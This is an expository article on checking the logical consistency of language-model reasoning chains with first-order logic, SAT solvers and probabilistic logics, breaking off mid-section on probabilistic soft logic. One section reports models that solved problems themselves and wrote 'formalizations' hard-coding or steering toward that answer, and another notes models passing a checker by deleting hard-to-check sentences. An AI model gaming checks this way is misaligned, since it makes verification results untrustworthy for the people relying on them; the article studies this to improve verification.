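# Checking the logical consistency of language model reasoning chains with probabilistic logic

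## What it means for a chain of reasoning to be consistent

A language model is a program that produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Many current models respond to a hard question by writing out a series of steps in ordinary sentences before they answer. This series is called a reasoning chain, or chain of thought. The way a model produces these sentences doesn't guarantee that a later one agrees with an earlier one, or follows from it. A consistency checker is a program that looks for such failures. It translates the steps into logical formulas, assigns probabilities where certainty isn't possible, and scores what it finds.

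A claim is a statement that can be true or false, and one reasoning step may contain several. A premise is a claim that the checker takes as given because it comes from the question, a source document, common knowledge or an earlier accepted step. Premises entail a claim if the claim must be true whenever they are. A contradiction is a set of claims that cannot all be true, and a gap is a step that the premises neither entail nor rule out.

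Suppose someone tells a model that the 3rd of the month was a Monday and asks whether Ana could have visited a museum that day. The museum's notice supplies a second premise, that it is closed on Mondays. Together, the premises entail that the museum was closed on the 3rd. If the model writes "It was open on the 3rd", it contradicts them. A program that compared sentences in pairs would miss this contradiction, because any two of the three claims could be true together. "Ana went there with her sister" would be a gap, because the premises neither prove nor disprove it.

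Suppose the question no longer gives the weekday, and the 3rd was actually a Tuesday. The model writes that the 3rd was a Monday and that the museum was therefore closed. Both claims are false, but the chain is consistent because nothing else in it or in the sources contradicts them. The conclusion is a carried-forward error, meaning a step that follows correctly from an earlier step that is wrong or unsupported. If the sources included a calendar, the claim that the 3rd was a Monday would contradict it, so consistency always depends on the premises the chain is checked against.

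### Four separate questions

People conflate four questions when they talk about "good reasoning": whether the claims are consistent with each other, whether each step follows, whether the premises are true, and whether the answer is right. Logic can address the first two. The truth of the premises depends on the world, and grading the answer requires knowing the right one.

*Logical Consistency of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (Ghosh, Hasan and colleagues, 2024) separates correctness from consistency with an example from film. Ghosh and colleagues asked the model Llama2-7B whether the Golden Globe for best director had honoured *Born on the Fourth of July*, which is true, and then whether it had honoured *Chamada a Cobrar*, which is false. The model accepted both statements, so it was right about one of them. Ghosh and colleagues count the two answers as inconsistent because they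 treat the second statement as the negation of the first and require opposite answers to a claim and its negation. The statements are not strictly negations of each other, since an award can honour many films, so the answers conflict only given the background fact that the second film did not win. A model that rejected the true statement and accepted the false one would pass this test while being wrong both times.

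An answer can also be right when a step leading to it is invalid. Feng, Weir and colleagues (2025), in *VeriCoT*, a method for checking chains with logic, give the example of Charlie, who was born in 2005 and lives with a parent. A child under 21 who lives with a parent qualifies for a benefit, and the question is whether Charlie qualifies in 2023. The premises support the step "Charlie is at most 18". If the model writes "at most 15" instead, it still reaches the correct answer, yes. Feng and colleagues class the faulty step as a contradiction, but on their own formulas it looks like a gap, because their commonsense premise only puts Charlie's age at 18 or less, and an age of 12 would satisfy both limits. A contradiction would also require a lower limit, for instance that a person's age is at least the current year minus the birth year, minus one.

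Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, tested whether knowing the right answer helps a model find faulty steps in a reasoning chain. They had four models check chains with and without the correct answer in the prompt. Including the answer made no significant difference in 11 of 12 comparisons and a negligible difference in the other. The researchers call a right answer necessary but not sufficient evidence of correct reasoning. "Necessary" seems too strong if premises may be false, because in the Tuesday version of the museum case a faultless inference leads to a wrong answer.

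It is harder to say how often right answers rest on bad steps. In *LogicTrack*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2026) translated each step into formulas and tested it. On ProntoQA, a set of deduction puzzles with invented words, Gemini-2.5 gave the right answer 99% of the time, but 64% of its steps did not pass. GPT-5-nano got every answer right with 11% of its steps unverified. These figures include steps that the program could not translate or could not decide, so an unverified step is not necessarily invalid. Some of the difference between the two models may also come from how they phrase their steps.

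### First-order logic, possible worlds and solvers

To hand such tests to a program, one has to write the claims in a formal language. The usual one is first-order logic, in the form that textbooks and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Classical Logic* (2000) present. Names stand for objects: *third* for the day, *ana* for the visitor. Predicates stand for properties and relations, so that Monday(third) means that the 3rd was a Monday and Visited(ana, third) that Ana visited on that day. The sign ¬ means "not", → means "if … then", ∀ means "for all" and ∃ means "there is". The museum's notice becomes

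∀d (Monday(d) → Closed(d)),

or "for every day d, if d is a Monday, the museum is closed on d". An implication is false only where its "if" part is true and its "then" part false, so an open Tuesday does not break the rule, and neither does a closed one. The formula ∃d Visited(ana, d) means that there is a day on which Ana visited.

People automatically read "open" as the opposite of "closed", but a program can do so only if someone writes the claim as ¬Closed(third) or adds a rule that no day is both open and closed. Propositional logic is simpler still, because it treats each sentence as a single letter and ignores what is inside. The notice, the weekday and the closure become A, B and C, and someone has to add the rule "if A and B, then C" to connect them.

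A possible world is one complete assignment of true or false to every basic statement. If the only basic statements are Monday(third) and Closed(third), there are four possible worlds. The rule excludes the world in which the 3rd was a Monday and the museum was open. The premise that the 3rd was a Monday excludes the two worlds in which it was not. The premises entail that the museum was closed, meaning that it is closed in every world they leave, which here is only one.

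A solver is a program that decides whether a set of formulas can all be true together, meaning that at least one world satisfies them all. It finds no such world for the rule, Monday(third) and ¬Closed(third). The rule and Monday(third) therefore entail Closed(third), because premises entail a claim when they cannot be true alongside its negation. A checker can classify any claim as entailed, contradicted or neither with two solver calls, one testing the premises with the claim and the other testing them with its negation.

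| Claim | Can it be true with the premises? | Can its negation? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The museum was closed on the 3rd | yes | no | entailed |
| The museum was open on the 3rd | no | yes | contradiction |
| Ana went there with her sister | yes | yes | gap |

For some first-order formulas, a solver stops without an answer, and the checker has to treat the step as undecided. The table also omits the case where the answer to both questions is "no", which arises only when the premises already contradict each other.

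### Why one contradiction makes everything provable

If the accepted premises include both "the museum was closed on the 3rd" and "the museum was not closed on the 3rd", they entail every claim. For example, they fail to entail that Ana is an astronaut only if there is a world in which all the premises are true and Ana is not an astronaut. There is no world in which all the premises are true, so they entail that she is an astronaut, and by the same argument that she is not.

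One can also derive the result step by step. If we assume that Ana is not an astronaut, the premises still yield both a statement and its negation. Classical logic rejects any assumption that leads to such a pair, so it is false that Ana is not an astronaut, which means that she is one. Logicians call this result explosion. Some of them object that the conclusion has nothing to do with the premises. Someone who has deduced both that a hot dog is a sandwich and that it is not (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example) has reason to distrust the premises, but hardly any reason to conclude that the economy is sound.

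If a contradiction gets into a checker's accepted premises, every later step passes the entailment test, no matter what it claims. *Rewarding Novel Deductions* (2026), which uses a solver to train models on logic problems, therefore counts a step as valid only if the problem's constraints entail it and it is consistent with them. Feng and colleagues test for contradiction before entailment and keep contradicted steps out of the accepted set. In *SymStep* (Usmanova, Gao and colleagues, 2026), a model solves puzzles one claim at a time while a program rejects any claim that conflicts with those already accepted. A consistency test alone lets unsupported guesses through, but this matters less in a puzzle with a single solution, where a wrong guess eventually leads to a contradiction.

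According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996), explosion became the standard view only towards the end of the nineteenth century. Paraconsistent logics block it. They are appealing partly because databases contain contradictions, from typing errors and multiple sources, that no clean-up is sure to remove. Similarly, someone reading a chain with one slip in twenty steps wants to find the slip and keep whatever does not depend on it. Another way to do this is to stay with classical logic and give the formulas weights, so that a conflict is penalised but does not make every statement follow.

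### Why language calls for degrees

Weights and probabilities also suit the way people write. "Closed on Mondays" rarely means every Monday without exception, but a single open holiday Monday makes the formula with ∀ false. It may also be unclear which formula a sentence translates to. "John is married, and Mary is single, or Joe is crazy" has two readings with different consequences, depending on where the brackets go.

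Possible worlds give a natural way to bring probability in. Nilsson (1986), in *Probabilistic Logic*, spread probability over the worlds and took the probability of a sentence to be the total for the worlds in which it is true. Let the museum's rule, as applied to the 3rd, have probability 0.9, and let the 3rd be a Monday with probability 0.95. The rule fails only in the world where the day is a Monday and the museum is open, so that world has probability 0.1. The Monday worlds sum to 0.95, which leaves 0.85 for a Monday with the museum closed. The remaining 0.05 belongs to the worlds where the 3rd is some other day, and nothing fixes how it divides between open and closed. The probability that the museum was closed therefore lies between 0.85 and 0.9. In general, for claims A and B,

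p(A → B) + p(A) − 1 ≤ p(B) ≤ p(A → B).

Someone who holds the two premises with these probabilities and assigns the closure a probability of 0.6 is inconsistent, even though no claim directly contradicts another. If both premises have probability 1, the range for the closure narrows to the single value 1, as in ordinary entailment.

A conclusion can be doubtful even when every step leading to it is valid, because the uncertainties of the premises can add up. If the uncertainty of a claim is 1 minus its probability, then the uncertainty of a validly drawn conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits this theorem to Patrick Suppes. If ten premises each have a probability of 0.95, the theorem guarantees only that the conclusion has a probability of at least 0.5. The probability can be as low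 as 0.5 only if no two premises are ever false together, but this cannot be ruled out without further information.

Deciding where the probabilities should come from is a separate difficulty. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are Language Models Rational?* that the probabilities a language model computes are for the next token in a text, not for claims about the world. They also distinguish logical coherence, which forbids believing both a claim and its negation, from the coherence of degrees of belief, which requires the probabilities of the two to sum to 1.

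### From probability logic to a checking task

Attempts to combine logic and probability date back at least to Augustus De Morgan and George Boole in the mid-nineteenth century. Nilsson was thinking of the expert systems of the 1980s, which reasoned from specialists' rules, many of them uncertain. In the early 2020s, researchers applied the idea to language models' answers. They asked a model many related questions, weighted each answer by the model's confidence, and used a solver to find the set of answers that violated the least total weight. Checks on written reasoning chains came later. Languages such as Markov logic, probabilistic soft logic and ProbLog attach weights or probabilities to first-order rules, but most published checkers use simpler forms, either weighted propositional claims or weighted constraints for a solver.

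The task takes a question, any sources that go with it and a reasoning chain. It outputs a score for each step, a score for the whole chain and a list of the claims that conflict. If the model writes that the museum was open on the 3rd and that Ana went with her sister, the list would contain the notice, the weekday and the claim that the museum was open. The step about the sister would not appear in any conflict, and how low it should score is a design choice. In the solver-based part of their score, Hu and colleagues give a proved step 1, a refuted step 0 and an undecided step a fixed value in between. Feng and colleagues report errors by kind, with "untranslatable" as a separate category so that nobody mistakes translation failures for reasoning failures.

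Scores of this sort are a substitute for proof. In much current mathematics, a person or a model can write the entire argument in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, which accepts it only if every step follows by rule. Once the argument passes, people only need to judge whether the formal statement is the theorem they meant.

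## Turning steps into first-order logic and testing them with a solver

An exact checker splits a reasoning chain into steps, translates each step into a formula, and uses a solver to test whether the formulas it has already accepted contradict or entail the new one. If they do neither, the checker searches for a missing premise before it labels the step. VeriCoT, the method of Feng and colleagues, covers all of these stages, and they published enough of its formulas for a reader to follow it closely. VeriCoT uses Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, for everything that involves reading English. It runs the tests with Z3, a solver that handles arithmetic as well as logic.

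### Splitting the text and choosing names

Models write chains with headings, bullet points and asides, so VeriCoT first rewrites the chain as a numbered list of sentences. The checker gives one verdict per step, so it matters how much each sentence contains. In one puzzle from ProofWriter, a collection of puzzles made of small sets of facts and rules, a step states that the mouse eats the tiger, that no other animal eats another, and that the tiger therefore visits the mouse. The whole step fails, although only the middle claim is at fault.

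The translator then needs names for the things and relations in each sentence. In the example of Charlie's benefit, the first step introduces *charlie*, *bob* (his parent), a birth year and the relation of living with someone. The second step, "Charlie is at most 18 years old in 2023", needs names for an age and a current year, which are not yet on the list. VeriCoT first prompts the language model to translate using only the existing names. If the model marks part of the sentence as impossible to express, VeriCoT uses another prompt to add the missing names and retries the translation, up to three times.

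New names are kept to a minimum because the solver treats predicates with different names as unrelated. If one step used LivesWith(charlie, bob) and another ResidesWith(charlie, bob), the solver would not find that either supports the other, and it would miss the contradiction if one step denied what the other asserted.

A predicate name can also leave out a detail that matters later. VeriCoT translates "Charlie qualifies for benefits in 2023" as Qualifies(charlie), without the year. Suppose a later step in the chain is that Charlie does not qualify in 2027, when he will be over the age limit. A translator that reused the same name would write ¬Qualifies(charlie), and the solver would report a contradiction even though both statements are true.

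### Testing a step and looking for premises

The four steps about Charlie become these formulas, where ∧ means "and":

1. birthYear(charlie) = 2005 ∧ LivesWith(charlie, bob) ∧ Parent(bob, charlie)
2. age(charlie, 2023) ≤ 18
3. ∀x ((age(x, 2023) ≤ 18 ∧ ∃y (LivesWith(x, y) ∧ Parent(y, x))) → Qualifies(x))
4. Qualifies(charlie)

VeriCoT keeps a set of accepted formulas, which starts empty. The empty set neither contradicts nor entails the first step, so the language model looks for a supporting premise and finds the same statement in the question. The second step needs a link between age and birth year. The model supplies the common-sense premise that a person's age in a given year is at most that year minus the birth year, which gives a maximum age of 2023 − 2005 = 18. For the third step, the model finds the benefit rule in the source document. Anyone aged 18 or less is under the rule's limit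 of 21, so the rule entails the step. The fourth step follows from the formulas already accepted.

A step can fail in three ways. VeriCoT labels it a *contradiction* if the accepted formulas rule it out, and *ungrounded* if the search for premises finds none that would entail it. The label *untranslatable* covers steps that the translator cannot express and formulas that still have syntax errors after several attempts. In a tax law example, a step stating that "there might be jurisdictional implications" fails because VeriCoT's formal language cannot express mere possibility. VeriCoT does not add contradictory or untranslatable steps to the accepted formulas, but the published algorithm seems to add ungrounded ones, which would let later steps depend on them.

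VeriCoT can label a claim ungrounded even when the source contradicts it. In the puzzle about the mouse, the claim that no other animal eats another contradicts the sentence saying that the rabbit eats the dog. VeriCoT called the claim ungrounded because it translates source sentences only when a step needs them, and no step had needed the one about the rabbit. It checks for contradictions only against the formulas it has already accepted, which may cover only a small part of the source.

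The search for premises is the least strict part of the procedure, because the language model is given the step and looks for a premise that would make it follow. In the tax example, one step says that a section of the statute covers all agricultural labour. VeriCoT adds the premise that the section covers anyone who performs agricultural labour, labels it common sense and accepts the step. This premise is the same formula as the central part of the step, so the solver has confirmed little more than that a statement entails itself.

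As a safeguard, VeriCoT can use a language model to judge the premises. On SARA, the set of tax-law questions this example comes from, the judge accepted 93.5% of the premises drawn from the source and 83.9% of those drawn from common sense. It rated 77% of the commonsense premises as necessary for the step they were meant to support. These figures are one language model's judgments of another's output, but they suggest that a careful reader would reject a noticeable minority of the premises.

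### What a failed check means

Feng and colleagues tested VeriCoT on ProofWriter, SARA and BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions with research abstracts as sources. They reported how many chains pass, how many of those end in the right answer (which they call precision), and how many chains end in the right answer overall. The last two columns of the table are calculated from these figures.

| Dataset | Chains that pass | Right answers among chains that pass | Right answers overall | Right answers among chains that fail | Share of right answers whose chain fails |
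|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWriter | 45.2% | 94.1% | 75.8% | 61% | 44% |
| BioASQ | 25.3% | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80% | 74% |
| SARA | 15.2% | 87.0% | 80.0% | 79% | 83% |

On ProofWriter, 45.2% of chains pass, and 94.1% of those reach the right answer, so 42.5% of all chains are both verified and right. The other 33.3 points of the 75.8% overall accuracy come from chains that fail verification but reach the right answer. Chains that pass are still more likely to be right than chains that fail (94% versus 61%). On BioASQ the rates are 84% and 80%, but only about 86 of the 340 chains passed, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The gap on SARA is wider, but it is based on about 56 chains.

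"Precision" here counts right answers, so it does not measure how often VeriCoT is right about a step. The figures also don't show why a chain with a right answer failed the check. The chain may contain a real error that didn't affect the answer, such as "at most 15" for Charlie's age, or an unnecessary claim, such as the one about the mouse. The reasoning may also have been correct but translated wrongly. Feng and colleagues found that ungrounded steps were the most common failure, but this label covers both bad reasoning and a failed search for premises.

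The passes depend heavily on that search. When Feng and colleagues turned off premise generation, the pass rate fell to 3.3% on ProofWriter, 2.9% on BioASQ and 0.6% on SARA. People and models leave most of their premises unstated, so a checker rejects nearly everything unless it supplies the missing ones. If it supplies them freely, though, it may end up approving premises it added itself.

Feng and colleagues also gave the verdicts back to the model and asked it to revise its chain. The pass rate rose to 60.1% on ProofWriter, 33.4% on BioASQ and 25.2% on SARA. Accuracy changed little, falling by 1.7 points on ProofWriter and rising by 0.6 on BioASQ and 1.4 on SARA. Their examples suggest that one reason is that the model repaired chains by deleting sentences the checker couldn't handle, such as the claim about other animals in the mouse chain and the remark about jurisdiction in the tax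 chain. This makes a chain easier to check but doesn't necessarily improve the reasoning.

### Checking while the model writes

Unlike VeriCoT, which checks finished chains, LogicTrack by Hu and colleagues checks each step before the model writes the next, so an early mistake is less likely to spread. The model must write each step in three parts: the premises it uses, an explanation that states any background knowledge (such as "a father is a parent"), and the new conclusion. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, translates the three parts together into first-order logic, and Z3 tests whether the premises and explanation entail the conclusion.

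Each step cites its own premises, so the checker does not have to search for them. But the solver uses only those premises, so a conclusion that contradicts an earlier, uncited step can pass. Such contradictions can arise because the explanations introduce new assumptions along the way, so the accepted steps don't all follow from one consistent set of premises.

LogicTrack's score for a step combines two parts:

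score = λ · fidelity + (1 − λ) · verification,

where λ sets their relative weight. Verification is the solver's verdict, with partial credit for undecided steps. Fidelity is 1 if the step's assumptions come from the given premises or from acceptable background knowledge, and are consistent with each other. Otherwise it is 0. The consistency condition guards against explosion. Fidelity also drops to 0 if the translator has slipped the statement under test in among the premises.

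LogicTrack accepts a step if it scores at least 0.8 and the chain's average score stays at 0.5 or above. If the step fails, the model receives a short description of the failure and rewrites the step. After two failed attempts, LogicTrack keeps the highest-scoring candidate and moves on, so a finished chain can still contain steps that failed.

Hu and colleagues tried this with seven fairly small models on eight benchmarks. The share of questions with both a right answer and a fully verified chain rose from 21.5% to 46.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 9.2% to 32.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Some of this rise comes from using the same checker to select the steps and to grade them. Accuracy, a more independent measure, rose from 70.7% to 78.5% for GPT-4o-mini and by between 0.2 and 4.3 points for the other six models.

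More verified steps did not always mean better answers. On LogiQA, a set of reading-comprehension problems, the share of GPT-4o-mini's steps that failed verification fell from 46% to 16%, but its accuracy also fell, from 62% to 55%. On SARA, the share of Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's steps that were unverified rose from 55% to 68%.

Hu and colleagues also tested each part of the score separately on SARA. GPT-4o-mini answered 60.3% of the questions correctly without LogicTrack, 71.0% with fidelity alone, and 73.2% with either verification alone or both. For Llama-3.1-8B, fidelity alone did slightly better than the full score. Fidelity relies mostly on a language model's judgement, so most of the improvement in answers did not require testing entailment. Some of it may come from giving the model another attempt. The solver had a much larger effect on how many steps passed verification, which is what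 the solver measures.

### How translations go wrong

A solver gives an exact verdict on the formulas, but a language model wrote those formulas. One of the successes that Feng and colleagues report for VeriCoT shows how much can depend on the wording. The BioASQ question is whether connexin hemichannels, which are pores in cell membranes, can deliver drugs. VeriCoT found a contradiction in the model's chain. Hemichannels let through molecules of up to 1,000 daltons (a unit of molecular mass), and large polymer drugs weigh more, yet the chain's last step is that these drugs can pass.

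The model originally concluded only that hemichannels "can transport various types of therapeutic molecules", and small drug molecules would fit that description. VeriCoT added the word "macromolecules" to the conclusion when it rewrote the chain as a list of steps.

The contradiction also depends on the direction of an implication. The source says that the channels allow the passage of molecules up to 1,000 daltons. VeriCoT translates this into a formula meaning that anything that gets through weighs at most 1,000 daltons. The converse, that anything weighing at most 1,000 daltons gets through, is at least as close to the source's wording, but it would leave open whether heavier molecules can also pass. A reader would probably take the sentence to mean both, so VeriCoT's choice is reasonable, but the formula doesn't show that a choice was made.

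After receiving the verdict, the model generated a new chain, which VeriCoT passed. The new chain relies on a statement in the source that Cx43 channels, a type of connexin channel, are permeable to small molecules and macromolecules. VeriCoT translated this with the wrong quantifier, as "every small molecule and every macromolecule can enter every Cx43 channel". It also accepted formulas stating that Cx43 channels are hemichannels, that whatever enters a hemichannel weighs at most 1,000 daltons, and that macromolecules weigh more. Since the chain includes the claim that a Cx43 channel exists, these formulas can all be true only if there are no macromolecules. The solver allows that possibility, so it reports no contradiction. If VeriCoT had translated the statement as "some macromolecule can enter some Cx43 channel", the solver would have found the contradiction again.

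The same idea can also end up with two names. The new chain declares one relation for a molecule entering a channel and another for a channel being permeable to a molecule, but no rule connecting them. The published formulas use only one of the two, so this does no harm. If a later step had used the other, the weight limit would not have applied.

Some background is so obvious that people usually leave it out. For example, VeriCoT has to add that the mouse and the tiger are different animals, because two names in first-order logic can refer to the same object.

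In *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors*, Bortolotti, Chen and colleagues (2026) measure how far a translation is from a known correct formula by comparing the possible worlds in which each is true. A translation is too strict if it excludes worlds it should admit, too permissive if it admits worlds it should exclude, and sometimes both. They study constraints on classifier outputs, but the distinction also predicts how a single wrong formula can mislead a step checker, provided that everything else is correct and the premises remain consistent.

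| Location of the error | Formula too strict | Formula too permissive |
|---|---|---|
| A premise | A gap can pass as entailed or look like a contradiction | An entailed step or a contradiction can look like a gap |
| The step itself | An entailed step can look like a gap or a contradiction, and a gap like a contradiction | A contradiction can look like a gap or pass as entailed, and a gap can pass as entailed |

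Missing background knowledge makes the premises too permissive, which may partly explain why ungrounded steps are so common. A premise that is too strict is more dangerous because it can make an unsupported step pass.

*Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models for Deductive Reasoning* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) tested models on translating whole problems for a solver. Small models often wrote invalid formulas, while larger ones wrote valid formulas with the wrong meaning. Invalid formulas are easy to notice because the solver can't run them, but it returns an ordinary verdict when a valid formula has the wrong meaning.

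On three standard sets of deduction puzzles, strong models such as Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 scored less than one percentage point higher when they translated the problems for a solver than when they reasoned step by step in words. The solver helped more on long problems. On artificial problems that needed 14 to 17 inference steps, the solver method kept 76.7% of its accuracy, compared with 62.2% for reasoning in words. Wang and colleagues had discarded any of these artificial problems on which a language model and the solver disagreed about the answer, so the remaining sentences may be easier to translate than ordinary prose.

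### Formulas that lead to a wanted answer

A model that works out an answer before translating a problem may write formulas that produce that answer. Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, looked for this in 2,000 attempts by three reasoning models, which write out a long train of thought before they respond. The prompt told the models to translate problems, such as scheduling meetings and solving logic grids, into programs and leave the solving to the programs. But in 85% of cases, the model began working out the solution in its train of thought.

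Most of the programs computed the answer afresh, so the extra work was only wasteful. But 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran, or 9%, used part of the answer in the notes. Of these, 47 printed it, 88 fixed some of the model's decisions in advance, and 28 searched in an order that would lead to that answer.

This is not visible in the results when the answer in the notes is right. When that answer was wrong, a correct answer came from none of the 19 programs that printed it, one of the 13 with some decisions fixed in advance, and 32% of the 84 that searched independently.

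Telling the models not to solve the problem reduced the behaviour by only about a quarter. Amonkar and colleagues had more success by replacing names, times and places with placeholders such as "Person1" and supplying the real values only when the program ran. This reduced the amount of text the models devoted to solving by 97%, with no loss of accuracy.

The same risk exists when a model translates a reasoning step, and it is probably greater when the prompt asks for premises that would support the step. A similar precaution would be to translate the sources before showing the model the conclusion. VeriCoT does the reverse when it looks for premises. LogicTrack translates premises and conclusion together, but its fidelity score at least penalises a premise taken from the statement under test.

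### Writing several translations and discarding the bad ones

The simplest remedy for a faulty formula is to return the solver's error message to the model and ask for a correction. Ni, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Draft-and-Prune* on AR-LSAT, a set of 230 logic puzzles from the American law school admission test. With no corrections, 88% of GPT-4o's programs ran, and 41% of those gave the right answer. With up to two rounds of corrections, 97% ran, and 47% of those were right. Allowing a third round got slightly more programs to run, but only 37% of those were right. Error messages help the model fix syntax, but a program that misstates the puzzle can run without producing one.

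Ni and colleagues therefore use the solver to look for signs that a program mistranslates the puzzle. The model writes 20 separate plans for translating a puzzle, and a program for each. Every puzzle has exactly one right option, but a program that omits a constraint may allow several, and one that makes a constraint too strict may allow none. Draft-and-Prune discards programs that allow several options or none, and takes the most common answer among the rest.

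With GPT-4, discarding these programs raised accuracy from 45.1% to 78.4%. When Ni and colleagues had GPT-4o translate each puzzle 20 times without plans and took the most common answer, accuracy levelled off at around 45%, while the full method reached 78.0% with the same model, using about 125,000 tokens per puzzle.

Of the 51 puzzles that GPT-4 still got wrong, 19 had all their programs discarded. In another 16, some programs survived, but each allowed exactly one option, which was incorrect. A solver cannot detect this kind of error from the program alone.

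The benefit also shrinks as models improve. DeepSeek-R1 rose from 83.0% to 93.8%, using ten translations per puzzle. Kimi-K2.5 solved 95.7% by reasoning in words and 95.4% with Draft-and-Prune. At that level, the main reason to translate is to have something a solver can check.

Only part of this method carries over to reasoning chains. A checker can discard translations whose premises contradict each other, if the sources themselves are consistent. It cannot require that exactly one option survive, because a step has no list of options and "neither entailed nor contradicted" is a legitimate result. It can also translate the same step several times and compare the verdicts. If they differ, the verdict depends on the translation.

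Other remedies aim to improve the translation itself. In *Divide and Translate*, Ryu, Kim and colleagues (2025) break complex sentences into parts, translate the parts, combine the results and check them with a solver. Ni and colleagues report that this method, CLOVER, solved 46.8% of the AR-LSAT puzzles with GPT-4o, well below Draft-and-Prune. In *Entailment-Preserving First-order Logic Representations in Natural Language Entailment*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2025) judge translations by whether a prover can derive one sentence's formula from the formulas of others when people agree that the sentence follows from them. Researchers can then test a translator without writing out a correct formula for every sentence, although two formulas can agree on the tested inferences and still differ on others.

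### From exact verdicts to weights

None of these remedies guarantees a correct formula, and a verdict usually depends on several formulas. On SARA, a tax-law dataset, VeriCoT's judge accepted 93.5% of premises drawn from the source and 83.9% of those drawn from common sense. If we treat these rates as probabilities and assume that errors are independent, a step that rests on two source premises and one common-sense premise has a 0.935 × 0.935 × 0.839, or about 73%, chance that all three are acceptable. An exact checker would report this step as "entailed", just as it would if none of the premises were in doubt.

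A single wrong formula can reverse such a verdict, as the quantifier did in the Cx43 example. Bortolotti and colleagues describe the same difficulty for classifiers. A formula used as a hard constraint gives zero probability to any output it excludes, even a correct one that the other evidence strongly favours. If the formula is only a penalty during training, an error in it biases the classifier but still leaves the correct output possible.

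There is some evidence that partial credit also helps with translations. In a variant of Draft-and-Prune, Ni and colleagues kept the programs that allowed several options and gave each program half a vote, split among the options it allowed. Accuracy with GPT-4o rose from 78.0% to 81.7%, but two stronger models gained little or nothing.

For a reasoning chain, the equivalent is to give each uncertain formula a probability, or to let the solver violate it for a penalty. In the first hemichannel chain, a checker might assign a probability of 0.7 to the reading that nothing heavier than 1,000 daltons gets through. If it treated every other formula as certain, it would report a contradiction with a probability of 0.7 and flag the sentence about 1,000 daltons for rechecking.

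## Choosing a probabilistic logic, with one example worked in each

If only one formula in a chain is doubtful, a checker can pass its probability straight on to the verdict. When several are doubtful and they conflict, the checker needs a way to combine them. Markov logic, probabilistic soft logic (PSL) and ProbLog each provide one, and they can give different answers about the same chain. A standard example in artificial intelligence is about a penguin called Tweety:

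1. Tweety is a penguin.
2. Penguins are birds.
3. Birds fly.
4. Penguins do not fly.
5. Therefore, Tweety flies.

The first three steps entail the conclusion, but the first and fourth entail its negation. In exact logic, the first four steps are therefore inconsistent and, by explosion, entail every claim.

A checker like that of Feng and colleagues adds formulas one at a time and leaves out any that conflict with those it has accepted. It would avoid this explosion, but its verdict would depend on the order of the steps. It would accept the first three, reject "penguins do not fly", and pass the conclusion. If the third and fourth steps were swapped, it would reject "birds fly" instead.

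People resolve the conflict by treating "birds fly" as a rule with exceptions. The formulas don't specify that the rule about penguins should override the more general one about birds, but giving the penguin rule a higher weight can have that effect.

### Markov logic

Richardson and Domingos (2006), in *Markov logic networks*, attach a weight to each first-order formula. A world that violates a formula becomes less probable, but not impossible. The first step is grounding, which means replacing the variables in each formula by every object they could stand for. The probability of a world x is then

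P(x) = (1/Z) · exp(w₁n₁(x) + w₂n₂(x) + …),

where w₁ is the weight of the first formula, n₁(x) is the number of its groundings that are true in x, and so on. Z is the number that makes the probabilities of all the worlds sum to 1.

Suppose it is certain that Tweety is a penguin, and the rules have weights of 3 ("penguins are birds"), 1 ("birds fly") and 2 ("penguins do not fly"). This leaves four possible worlds:

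| Tweety is a bird | Tweety flies | Weights of the satisfied rules | Exponential of the total | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 3 + 1 = 4 | 54.6 | 0.24 |
| yes | no | 3 + 2 = 5 | 148.4 | 0.66 |
| no | yes | 1 | 2.7 | 0.01 |
| no | no | 1 + 2 = 3 | 20.1 | 0.09 |

In the last two worlds, "birds fly" counts as satisfied because Tweety isn't a bird. Adding up the rows gives a probability of about 0.25 that Tweety flies and 0.90 that Tweety is a bird. Without the rule that penguins do not fly, the probability that Tweety flies would be 0.72.

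The weight of a formula is the difference in log probability between a world that satisfies it and an otherwise identical world that doesn't. If "penguins are birds" were the only rule, a weight of 3 would give Tweety a probability of e³/(1 + e³), or 0.95, of being a bird. The other two rules lower this to 0.90 because they conflict if Tweety is a bird. The probability of a claim therefore depends on more than the weight of the rule that supports it.

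The scale of the weights matters too. Doubling all three leaves their ratios unchanged but lowers the probability that Tweety flies from 0.25 to 0.12. The number of objects also matters, because every grounding counts separately. If a chain named ten penguins, a world in which all ten flew would lose a factor of e² for each penguin.

Richardson and Domingos normally assume that different names refer to different objects and that every object has a name. VeriCoT states the first assumption separately for each pair of names. Building it into the logic makes those statements unnecessary, but it causes errors if a chain calls the same person "Charlie" in one step and "the applicant" in another. The checker then has to merge the names or add an "is the same as" predicate and rules for it. The second assumption fails for a step such as "someone left the door open", unless the translator invents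 a name for that person.

### Finding the least costly world

When a checker only needs to know which claims to give up, it can use weighted MaxSAT, which finds the world where the violated formulas have the lowest total weight. In the order of the table, the totals for the four worlds are 2, 1, 5 and 3. The lowest is for the world in which Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly, which violates only "birds fly". With the same weights, the world that MaxSAT finds is always the most probable one in Markov logic.

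The method returns a single world and doesn't show how close the alternatives were. If "birds fly" had a weight of 1.9 instead of 1, the result would be the same, although the world in which Tweety is a bird that flies would be almost as probable.

Giving the conclusion its own weight can also change the result. Suppose the checker gives "Tweety flies" a weight of 1.5 because the model stated it confidently. The world in which Tweety is a bird that doesn't fly now has a penalty of 2.5, and the world in which Tweety is a bird that flies still has a penalty of 2, so the solver accepts the conclusion. If the model's confidence came from the rule that birds fly, the checker has counted that rule twice.

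### Probabilistic soft logic

PSL allows truth values between 0 and 1. Bach, Broecheler and colleagues (2015), in *Hinge-Loss Markov Random Fields and Probabilistic Soft Logic*, define the basic operations on truth values a and b as follows:

- not a = 1 − a
- a and b = max(a + b − 1, 0)
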